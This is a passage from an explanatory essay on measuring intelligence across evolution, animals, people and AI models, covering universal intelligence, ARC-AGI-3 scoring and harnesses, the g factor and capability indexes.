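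We could count the money the thief spends as part of his effort, but then we would need to know how many attempts a dollar is worth. Economists would look at market prices. Yudkowsky replied that somebody still has to set those prices, and that we couldn't use an economy's own prices to judge how intelligent the economy is. Natural selection has no prices. Some advantages also require no money or effort. A thief who happens to overhear the combination gets the same K score as one who works it out instantly.

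Luck is easier to deal with, at least in principle. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of 14 million to one achieves 23.7 bits with one ticket. This advantage disappears over many lotteries, which is why K uses average costs. Researchers can run a computer program many times to estimate its average cost, but they have only one run of the evolution of life on Earth. Even many runs of a program may not be enough. *The Value of a Prompt* (2026), which measures how much a prompt reduces the typical cost of getting a particular result from a language model, avoids one such average because rare successes can make it impractical to estimate. If a model succeeds once in a million attempts, 1,000 attempts will probably produce no successes.

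### Putting different solvers on one scale

These difficulties largely disappear if the solvers face the same problem. Imagine a lock with 20 switches and a display that shows how many are in the right position. Resetting all the switches at random opens the lock after about a million tries on average. A simple evolutionary algorithm flips one switch at random and keeps the change if the displayed number goes up. Starting with ten switches right, it needs about 59 tries. A person who goes through the switches in order needs at most 20. The algorithm has a K of about 4.2 and the person about 4.7.

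The difference between the two scores is the logarithm of 59/20, because the million tries cancel out. So we can rank solvers that reach the same goal by the amount of a resource they use, without agreeing on a blind search to compare them with. The ranking still depends on which resource we count, because a computer that makes 1,000 tries a second opens the lock long before the person does. If the lock had no display, neither the algorithm nor the person would do much better than chance.

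The blind search affects the comparison only when the problems differ, and these comparisons are the least reliable because the choice of blind search is arbitrary. The flatworm's K is 21 and the amoeba's is about 2, but we can't conclude that the flatworm is more intelligent, because growing a head that tolerates barium is a different problem from finding food.

K casts doubt on Kurzweil's claim that evolution is barely better than chance. Yudkowsky supposes that evolution has had about 10⁴⁴ experiments in 3.85 billion years. There are about that many possible DNA sequences 73 letters long, and an eye depends on many genes, most of them far longer. Many different sequences could produce an eye, and nobody knows how many. But unless at least one random sequence in 10⁴⁴ would produce one, a blind search would need more trials than evolution has had. The tiny bias Kurzweil describes may fit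 a single mutation well, but K for the accumulated result is probably very far above zero.

People would also score far above zero on many problems, so this doesn't show who would score higher. Yudkowsky is confident that human engineers, given the same time and the same 10⁴⁴ experiments, would make things "overwhelmingly superior to biology". This is the right kind of comparison because both sides get the same resources, but nobody can carry it out.

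## Tests designed for any kind of system

If we can only compare solvers fairly on the same problems, we need problems that any solver could attempt and a way to score the answers that doesn't depend on how well people usually do. One proposal is to test a solver on every problem that a computer could set.

### Averaging over every environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter described a measure of intelligence for any kind of system. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. The two take turns, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Nobody has to explain the goal in words, so the framework can be used for a dog, a person or a program.

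An agent's universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)). The sum covers every environment that a program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

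Two agents and three environments are enough to show how this works. In the first environment, the agent earns a reward whenever it does something different from its previous action. In the second, it can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb up for nothing and earn eight times as much on the next turn by sliding down. The third is chess. One agent is a simple learner that remembers which actions paid off and looks two turns ahead. The other is a chess program that can't learn anything else. I have made up the figures, and the real complexity of chess would be far more than ten bits:

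| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing actions | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Slide | 5 bits | 0.031 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 |

Multiplying each reward by its weight and adding up the results gives 0.138 for the learner and 0.017 for the chess program. The learner scores about eight times as high, even though the chess program plays perfectly. Legg and Hutter similarly expect a very low score for Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which would have been useless if the rules of chess had changed.

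They favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits what we have seen. IQ tests rely on it too. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explicitly rejects this reason for the weights.

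The measure needs no norm group, but nobody can calculate it exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. It is also hard to apply to evolution. We could treat the genes of each generation as an action and the number of offspring as the reward, but we can't have natural selection read a slide or play chess.

### Free thinking time and unlimited lives

Universal intelligence measures time only in turns. In the first two environments above, the available reward halves every turn, so an agent that takes many turns to learn misses most of it. But its score is the same whether it thinks for a second or a billion years between turns.

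AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, gets the highest possible score. Before each action, it considers every environment it might be in and everything that could happen next, which no real computer could do.

Smith (2006), in *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (and consequences)*, started from a similar idea but thought that solving problems faster should count as more intelligent. He constructed an algorithm that, in the long run, is as intelligent as any other by his definition. He admitted that its enormous constant factors make it too slow to use in practice, even though the definition counts speed.

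Another difficulty is deciding how long to give the agent to learn. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn with one that explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 per turn, and then earns 1. After 100 turns, the first has about 90 points and the second has 36. But the second overtakes it after 640 turns, so which agent is better depends on when we stop the test.

If a test never ends, even an extremely slow learner can do well on it. In *Comparison between the two definitions of AI*, Dobrev (2013) notes that if a program lives forever, any finite period of training makes no difference to its average performance. A robot that needed a thousand years to learn to sweep a floor could then count as intelligent. Dobrev points out that an immortal program would also match any real person, because the person eventually dies and the program would do no worse than a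 dead person from then on.

His other definition limits a program's life to 100 games of at most 1,000 steps each. This rules out the thousand-year learner, but someone has to choose the limit. Because evolution learns so slowly, that choice could largely determine its score.

### The choice of reference machine

An environment's complexity also depends on the language used to describe it. Chess needs a long program in most programming languages, but a very short one in a language with a built-in command for chess. Legg and Hutter call the computer that runs the programs the reference machine. They argue that the choice of machine hardly matters, because any such machine can imitate any other by using a fixed extra program. Switching machines therefore changes K by no more than the length of that program, which should be small for reasonable machines.

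However, a small change in K can greatly change the weights. Adding ten bits to an environment's complexity divides its weight by 1,024.

In the example above, one bit is enough to reverse the ranking. Suppose we build a new machine on which the program "0" means chess, and every other program is an old one with a "1" in front. The complexity of chess falls to one bit, and the other two environments become one bit more complex. The learner now scores 0.119 and the chess program scores 0.508.

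Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this problem is general. Any behaviour that a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, can score as close to the maximum as we like if we choose the right reference machine. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent sticks to the chosen behaviour, but permanently stops all reward once it does anything else. The reference machine gives this environment almost all the weight. By the same method, a version of AIXI designed for one machine can score close to the minimum on another.

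Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural. We could refuse to use them, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried weighting machines by how easily they can imitate one another, but no stable set of weights exists. We could also require the machine to have a short translation into some standard one, but then we would have to choose the standard.

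The measure is still useful. Nobody would seriously propose a machine with chess built in, and on most sensible machines an agent that learns many simple games would probably score higher than one that learns none. But the measure can't settle a close comparison, such as one between a person and a good language model, without an argument about which machine to use.

We can't avoid the choice by giving every problem the same weight. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published a "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that all search methods that never try the same option twice perform equally well on average over all possible problems. A similar result holds for prediction. Suppose a solver sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of zeros and ones and has to guess the third. Of the eight possible strings, each opening pair is followed by 0 in one and by 1 in another, so any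 rule for guessing is right exactly half the time.

The theorem shows that a measure of general ability has to give some problems more weight than others, but it doesn't show that general intelligence is impossible. It applies when every problem is equally likely, and most of the problems it covers have no pattern. In the real world, the past is often a good guide to the future, so some methods can be better than others. The theorem also counts only the number of options tried, so two methods that are equal by this count may need very different amounts of computation.

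### A test that adapts to the subject

In 2010, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe tried to turn universal intelligence into a practical test. They called it an "anytime" test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still have an estimate. The estimate improves the longer the test runs.

The test begins with very simple, short exercises. If the subject does well, the next exercise is harder, and if not, it is easier. The exercises also get longer as the test continues. Testers can therefore use the same test for subjects of very different speeds and abilities, without knowing in advance whether a subject is more like an insect or a mathematician. Rewards and penalties balance out, so a subject that acts at random scores about zero, as Kurzweil wanted.

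Unlike universal intelligence, the anytime test also limits real time. A subject that thinks for too long between actions gets fewer turns to learn. The complexity of an exercise includes how much computation it needs, which excludes environments whose responses would take a computer years to calculate.

In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, gave people and a simple learning program a test based on these ideas. The subject moved between connected cells, where one object left rewards and another left penalties. The program used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. It scored about the same as the people.

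Hardly anyone would conclude that the program was as intelligent as the people, because it couldn't hold a conversation or plan a journey. Their scores were probably similar because the exercises didn't require those abilities, or most of the others that people are good at. Very simple environments rarely contain language, familiar objects or other people, and a table of past rewards may be enough to do well in them. The study was also small, so it could have missed a modest difference.

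But we reject the result only because we were already sure that people are more intelligent than a Q-learning program. Although people are no longer the norm group, we still use them to check whether the test works. We can't check a score for evolution this way, because we are trying to find out whether evolution is more or less intelligent than people.

### How efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), then a software engineer at Google, argued against measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to learn, but a chess program may owe its skill entirely to the people who wrote it. In Chollet's view, calling the program intelligent confuses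 the process of intelligence with what that process has produced.

This distinction fits evolution well. An eye is a product, and natural selection is the process that developed its design. We would judge natural selection by how efficiently it developed that design, not by how good the eyes are.

Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much skill a system gains from given experience and built-in knowledge. Leaving out some details, the formula for reaching a fixed level of skill at one task is:

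Efficiency = difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)

The formula's numerator is larger when the task is less like anything the system has encountered. The full measure averages the result over many tasks. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on equally unfamiliar tasks. One starts with 20 bits of relevant knowledge and gets 30 more from experience, while the other starts with 60 and gets 15. The first used 50 bits in total and the second used 75, so the first is 1.5 times as efficient, although it needed twice as much experience. The formula doesn't include time, and Chollet treats efficiency in time, computation and energy separately.

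He set three conditions for a fair comparison. The systems must be able to attempt the same tasks, we must compare them at the same level of skill, and they must have similar built-in knowledge.

People and language models can meet the first two conditions. We can give both the same set of puzzles and measure how much practice each needs to get 80% right. They don't meet the third, because the model has already learned from more text than anyone could read, but lacks a person's evolved brain and years of experience handling objects.

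Natural selection had no set task when it produced the eye, so a comparison with people fails the first condition. But an experimenter could set one, such as changing an enzyme so that it still works at 70°C. Biologists already evolve enzymes in the laboratory. A chemist or a language model could attempt the same task by reasoning about the enzyme's structure. The 70°C target could apply to all three, which would satisfy the second condition too.

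The third condition would still not be met, because laboratory evolution starts with a working enzyme, the chemist starts with a human brain and a degree in chemistry, and the model starts with whatever its training text contained about enzymes. Chollet's formula would allow for these differences if we could measure them in bits, but nobody knows how to do that for an enzyme or a degree.

### Counting moves in unfamiliar games

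Chollet's practical solution was to design puzzles that need very little knowledge. The latest set is ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the games assume only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that act with a purpose. They use no words, numbers or cultural symbols, such as green for "go". Players get no instructions and must discover both the rules and the goal. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation said it hoped that counting moves would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn.

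Each game has several levels. If people need h moves for a level and the machine needs a, then:

Level score = (h / a)²

A machine that needs ten times as many moves as people scores 1% on a level, and one that needs twice as many scores 25%. Using fewer moves than people earns a small bonus, but the score for a whole game can't go above 100%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

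Squaring the ratio can change which machine ranks first. Suppose one machine matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck, while another finishes all five but always needs twice as many moves as people. The first scores 40% and the second 25%. Without squaring, the second would score 50% and rank first. The designers wanted to penalise inefficiency heavily, but we could just as reasonably care more about whether a machine can finish the game.

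Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation accepted a game if at least two of them completed it. The claim that people can solve all the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve each one. For each level, the human figure, h, is roughly the median number of moves among the people who completed it. It excludes people who got stuck, so it represents a fairly successful player.

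The rules were stricter in an earlier version. In March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the standard was the second-best of the ten players. At that point, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was third with 0.25%. Opus led with 0.50% in the April version of the paper, though the order doesn't mean much when scores are this low. An easier standard can't explain why GPT-5.4's score fell slightly, so something else must have changed too.

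Because the test counts only moves, the model can compute for any length of time between them, much like Legg and Hutter's agents. But the foundation's competition limits entries to nine hours on a single graphics processor, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026).

### Two scores on the same day

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows the model each screen and passes its moves back to the game. A language model doesn't automatically remember its earlier work from one request to the next, so the harness determines how much of that work the model can use.

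Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which let it keep only the notes it chose to write for itself, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's reasoning between moves and condensed histories that grew too long.

Memory seems to have mattered more than extra thinking. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% using the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than it scored using the Standard harness at maximum effort. On the games it solved both ways, Astra used 49% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) with the adapter and was about 3.7 times as fast.

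An earlier OpenAI model had shown a similar effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes settings that kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning between moves and summarised older material. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.3% with these settings and 7.8% on the official test. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, so the settings determined which model was ahead. But 38.3 is nearly five times 7.8, while OpenAI reported a threefold gain, so the two scores may come from different sets of games. The public games are easier than the private ones used for official scores.

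Chollet responded that general-purpose settings are fair if they are available to every customer and weren't developed for this test. He acknowledged that letting companies use different settings creates a "potential parity issue", but found this acceptable as long as the settings and costs are reported. By contrast, a Duke University harness written for particular games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but left it at 0% on another.

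Astra's score on the Standard harness is better for comparing it with other companies' models, because they all play under the same conditions. Its score with the adapter seems fairer for comparing it with people, since the human players could remember their reasoning between moves. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, presumably with the adapter. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation describes this as "effectively reaching human parity" on the test.

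Comparing costs instead of moves would favour people. The Standard run cost about $26,000 and the adapter run about $19,000, or roughly $470 and $340 per game across the 55 games in the set. The human players received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or at most about $21 per game.

### What the players already know

The comparison also assumes that people and models start with similar knowledge of such games. The foundation has reason to doubt this for its two earlier tests. During one of them, Google's Gemini 3 correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 stood for green and 6 for magenta, although nobody had told it the colour code. Its training data probably included a lot of material from the tests.

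Something similar may have helped Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, since Anthropic developed the model after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this result with the model's result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, but the Witness results aren't enough to establish what data Anthropic used. If Opus 5 did practise on such games, its moves during the test are only a small part of the experience that Chollet's formula should count.

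People have the advantage of having looked at coloured shapes all their lives, while a model may receive each screen as a grid of 4,096 numbers. The foundation doesn't think this is what holds models back, because they solved some games in that format when given the right harness. But according to the full title of *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, perception, not planning, governs performance on ARC-AGI-3. If so, part of the gap between people and weaker models may be due to how each perceives the games.

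An evolutionary algorithm could play these games too, but it would almost certainly do very badly. Every attempt uses up moves, and the foundation normally stops a machine that takes more than five times as many moves on a level as people do. The designers intended this, because they regard blind trial and error as a sign of low intelligence. Kurzweil put evolution near zero because it takes so many years, and ARC-AGI-3 would also put it there, but because it makes so many attempts.

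## Whether one general ability runs through people, animals and machines

An evolutionary algorithm that nearly matches a person on the lock with a display can still do very badly at ARC-AGI-3. If a single general ability determined success at both, the two tests should rank solvers in roughly the same order. Among people, those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and g summarises this pattern. Whether g or anything like it also applies to animals and machines depends on what it measures.

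### How psychologists find g

Psychologists give several tests to a large group of people and work out how strongly each pair of tests correlates. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that the correlations were positive even between tests that seemed to have little in common. The correlations in this table are invented, but their sizes are realistic:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Pattern puzzles | Digits backwards |
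|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Pattern puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digits backwards | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Spearman proposed that one factor lay behind all such correlations. A test's loading is how strongly it reflects that factor. If nothing else connects the tests, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, in the order of the table, fit these figures exactly. Vocabulary and arithmetic, for example, correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Real results never fit exactly, because similar tests usually have something in common besides the general factor.

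Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variation that the factor accounts for. Here that share ranges from 64% for vocabulary to 25% for digits backwards and averages about 44%. Many researchers use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variation. On the same table, its first component captures more, 57%, because it also picks up some variation specific to individual tests. In people, the first component typically accounts for 40–60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

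The result doesn't depend much on the choice of tests. Krakauer cites a study in which g scores from independently designed sets of tests correlated above 0.95. These scores also help predict how people do in education and at work.

But g only describes how people differ from one another. If everyone got twice as many answers right, the correlations would stay the same. If everyone had identical scores, there would be no correlations to analyse, however clever they were.

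Evolution can't have a score for general intelligence, or g, because factor analysis needs many test-takers and there has been only one history of life on Earth. A biologist could perhaps set several tasks for each of the 12 populations of bacteria in Lenski's experiment, and check whether those that adapted quickly to one task also adapted quickly to the others. But any general factor found this way would describe differences among those populations, and couldn't be used to compare evolution's intelligence with a person's.

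### Positive correlations without a single cause

Even among people, g may not be an ability that anyone has. In 1916 another British psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed that the same correlations could arise from many small, unrelated abilities. Each test uses some of these abilities, and two tests correlate because they share some of them.

Suppose there are 10,000 small abilities, all equally important. The vocabulary test uses a random 64% of them and the arithmetic test a random 49%. They will have about 3,136 abilities in common, and the correlation is:

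3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56

If the pattern puzzles use 36% and the digits 25%, the other correlations also match the table. A single factor and 10,000 unrelated abilities therefore predict the same results, so we can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

In 2006, the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed a third explanation, that abilities help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary finds it easier to follow an arithmetic lesson, and a child who reasons well can guess what new words mean. Suppose two abilities have unrelated natural limits, but each ends up at its own limit plus 30% of the other ability's final level. They will then correlate at 2 × 0.3 / (1 + 0.3²), or about 0.55.

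Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that would cause it. The pattern is well established, but the capacity is not. Psychometric g could be only a summary, like a share index, which describes how a stock market is doing without causing any price to rise.

### Comparing animals

A general factor also seems to exist within some animal species. In *Intelligences and Brains*, Delius and Delius describe a 2009 study of tamarin monkeys whose researchers attributed part of the difference between individuals to general intelligence, which Delius and Delius consider plausible. Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed such research in 2017 and thought the results for rodents and primates were consistent with general intelligence, but that the factor still needed validation, especially in primates. The dispute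 about correlation and cause in people applies here too, because a hungry or fearless monkey may do better at every task that offers food, whatever its intelligence.

A general factor within each species doesn't let us rank one species against another. Suppose rats that learn well about smells also tend to learn well about pictures, and the same is true of pigeons. But rats as a group do better with smells and pigeons with pictures, so if we put all the animals together, the two abilities may well be negatively correlated.

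The psychologist Harry Harlow and his colleagues tried to compare species by how quickly they learned to learn. In their task, an animal chooses between two objects, such as a toy car and a toy aeroplane, and one of them always hides a reward. Once the animal has learned which one, it gets a new pair. An animal that understands the task needs only one try with each new pair, because the first choice shows where the reward is.

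Macaques reached this point after about 100 pairs, chimpanzees after about a dozen, and most children aged six or seven after two or three. Rats, which are active at night, hardly improved in an early study that made them learn by looking at patterns in daylight. When other researchers used smells instead, rats did considerably better. Two dolphins failed to transfer what they had learned from one pair of images to another, but they easily learned the corresponding connections between sounds, and did better with sounds than pigeons had done with images. Delius and Delius report that researchers have largely given up looking for a universal test of animal intelligence and instead study how animals do on a wider range of tasks.

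In the 1980s the British psychologist Euan Macphail went further and proposed, as a null hypothesis, that vertebrates other than people don't differ in intelligence, and that apparent differences come from their senses, movements and response to rewards. The experiments with rats and dolphins show why he took this seriously. The hypothesis is hard to refute, since a defender can always suggest that a species did badly because the test didn't suit it. But it seems less plausible for apes and monkeys, which have similar senses and hands. A 2006 comparison across a series of tasks found that apes generally did better than monkeys.

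It also matters which part of a task we compare. In one experiment, animals and people learned that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats E, and then had to choose between B and D for the first time. Pigeons took longer than squirrel monkeys to learn the pairs, and the monkeys took longer than children, but all three did about equally well on the new pair. University students learned the pairs much faster than the children or pigeons, yet about a third of them chose randomly between B and D, even though their intelligence scores were no lower than the others'. They had apparently memorised each pair as a whole, which helped them learn quickly but didn't help them with a new pair.

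William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell raised a more basic objection to ranking species in a 1969 paper. They criticised comparative psychologists for arranging living animals on a ladder, with fish near the bottom and people at the top, as if each had evolved from the one below. Monkeys did not evolve from pigeons or rats. All three descend from a common ancestor and have been evolving ever since. We can still find that monkeys do better than pigeons on some task, but the result doesn't measure how far evolution has progressed.

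### A general factor in language models

Factor analysis suits language models better than species, because hundreds of models exist and they can all take the same tests. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the typical correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. The correlation is nearly as high when the two benchmarks are of different kinds as when they are of the same kind.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Krakauer both found one dominant factor. So did Ilić and Gignac in 2024, in a larger study that Krakauer uses for comparison:

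| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

All three figures are higher than the 40–60% typical of people, although they come from different methods. The *ADELE technical blog* says that studies have found one, two or three factors, and attributes the disagreement mainly to differences in the models and benchmarks each study included. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a general factor as well as further connections between tests with similar content, much as psychologists do in people.

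The general factor may be weakening. Krakauer divided the models by release date and found that the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that models have begun to specialise. Four models are far too few to show this, as he partly acknowledges. With four models and four benchmarks, the first component would usually explain more than half of the variation even if the scores were random.

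His other evidence for specialisation is also weaker than it looks. After he removed the general factor from the scores of the 19 models, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But all five benchmarks had almost the same loading, so removing the factor is much like subtracting each model's own average from its scores. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so if some are positive, others have to be negative. With five benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The clearly positive correlations that remained between advanced mathematics and science questions, and between simpler arithmetic and programming, are more informative.

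### Whether the factor is ability or training

If children aged from 5 to 15 took a vocabulary test and an arithmetic test, their scores would correlate very strongly, because the older children would do better on both. Even shoe size would correlate with the scores. Language models differ in a similar way, since newer ones have generally had more training and do better on almost everything.

Krakauer tried to allow for this by comparing each model's scores with those expected for its release date. The first component then explained 77% of the variation instead of 90%. Release date therefore accounts for some of the general factor, but a large part of it remains.

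Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, instead controlled for a model's size, measured by its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts). This lowered the average correlation among 19 tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. A standard factor analysis of the same tasks had produced one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variation. Shared variation excludes whatever is specific to a single task, so this figure isn't comparable with those in the table above. Kearns considers the factor a proxy for size, which seems too strong because size accounted for only about 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

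Correcting for size may also remove part of the ability we want to measure, because larger models may be more capable. Correcting the children's scores for age would similarly hide the fact that fifteen-year-olds know more than five-year-olds.

Shared training could produce the correlations too. Models learn from much of the same text, and their developers know which benchmarks people will use to judge them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" one, a single ability determines how well a model does on very different tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, developers have to work on each ability separately, but the abilities improve together because customers want all of them.

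Epoch AI found a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. The first component explained about half the variation in its data, and Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on a second, borderline component. These models were unusually good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on computer tasks, and that work apparently didn't make the models equally good at the other two.

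Developers could investigate general ability more directly than psychologists can, by training copies of one model on different skills and checking which other scores improve. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether it correlates with the general factor. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they don't know what is unusual for it.

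### One scale for models, and people on it

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns a model's benchmark results into one number, which Epoch AI compares to an IQ. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. In simplified form, the expected score is:

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here, a measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If a is 0.1 and the benchmark's difficulty is 140, a model with an index of 130 should score 27% and one with an index of 150 should score 73%. Models that have never taken the same benchmark can still get comparable indexes if results from other models link the benchmarks they took.

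The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI set it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Epoch AI says a ten-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the intervals depend on the statistical model's assumptions, as they do for IQ. This is a fair objection to the size of the gaps, but stretching part of the scale would not change which AI model is ahead. A more practical limitation is that a model can excel in one specialised field and still score low on the index.

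Putting people on the same scale creates a bigger problem. Most people get nearly everything right on the original ARC-AGI puzzles but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Many models do well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) points out that a single index can't rank people above these models on one test and below them on the other, and replaces it with four separate scores.

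The best models scored above every human group, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts. These estimates are uncertain because only 6% of the possible results were available and four of the ten runs of the analysis placed people differently. They also depend on the assumption that experts are at least as good as average people at every skill. But the basic conflict between the two kinds of test also appears in the raw scores, which don't depend on such assumptions. Like rats and pigeons, people and models may each have a general factor without having the same one.

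### Whether general intelligence exists

Kevin Kelly, a founder of the technology magazine *Wired*, argues that intelligence has many dimensions and no single scale. The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, which criticises his view, quotes his rule for minds and machines: "You cannot optimize every dimension. You can only have tradeoffs." Kelly thinks a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist.

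The post replies that human abilities mostly go together, which we would not expect if getting better at one made people worse at another. But trade-offs and positive correlations can coexist. People who spend more on housing also tend to spend more on cars because they have more money, even though each of them could buy a better car by choosing a cheaper home. Similarly, a model with twice the training can improve at everything, even if its developers had to divide that training between skills. The post's stronger point is that human brains have limits that machines need not share, such as the energy a body can supply and the size of the birth canal.

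The French computer scientist Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast in late 2025 that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He thinks human intelligence seems general only to humans. His main example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because people can't remember and search enough possible moves.

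Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that the brain is general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could in principle learn anything that a computer can calculate. He also thought it remarkable that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

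LeCun and his co-authors replied the following year in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even if the brain can learn anything in principle, people have too little time, memory and attention to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Both sides use "general" too broadly to help with comparisons. With unlimited time and memory, blind search could also learn anything computable, so Hassabis's criterion doesn't show what is special about the brain. The other side's point that the brain can learn only a tiny fraction of possible rules is no more informative, because the same is true of any solver. The number of rules that assign a yes or no to every combination of 20 switches has more than 315,000 digits, and nearly all of these rules have no pattern.

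Neither argument affects g. It concerns only how people differ from one another, so it would exist even if every person played chess worse than a computer.

Goldfeder and colleagues would rather judge a system by how fast it learns new tasks, but the result again depends on when we start counting the learning time. In November 2026, after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude, LeCun pointed out that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while self-driving cars still can't drive everywhere after billions of hours of data. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes a reader's reply that the 17-year-old also had 17 years of training.

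### Ranking without a single scale

We don't need to settle whether general intelligence exists to rank some systems. If one is at least as good as another at every task, and better at one or more, we can rank it higher without combining the tasks into a single score. Here are three systems with made-up scores out of 100:

| System | Puzzles | Essays | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 70 |
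| B | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 95 | 30 |

A scores higher than B on every task, so it ranks higher however we weight the tasks, even if the step from 50 to 60 isn't as large as the step from 80 to 90. We can't rank C against either A or B without choosing weights. If all three tasks count equally, A averages 80 and C averages 55, but if essays count for 80% and the other two tasks for 10% each, C leads A by 83 to 80.

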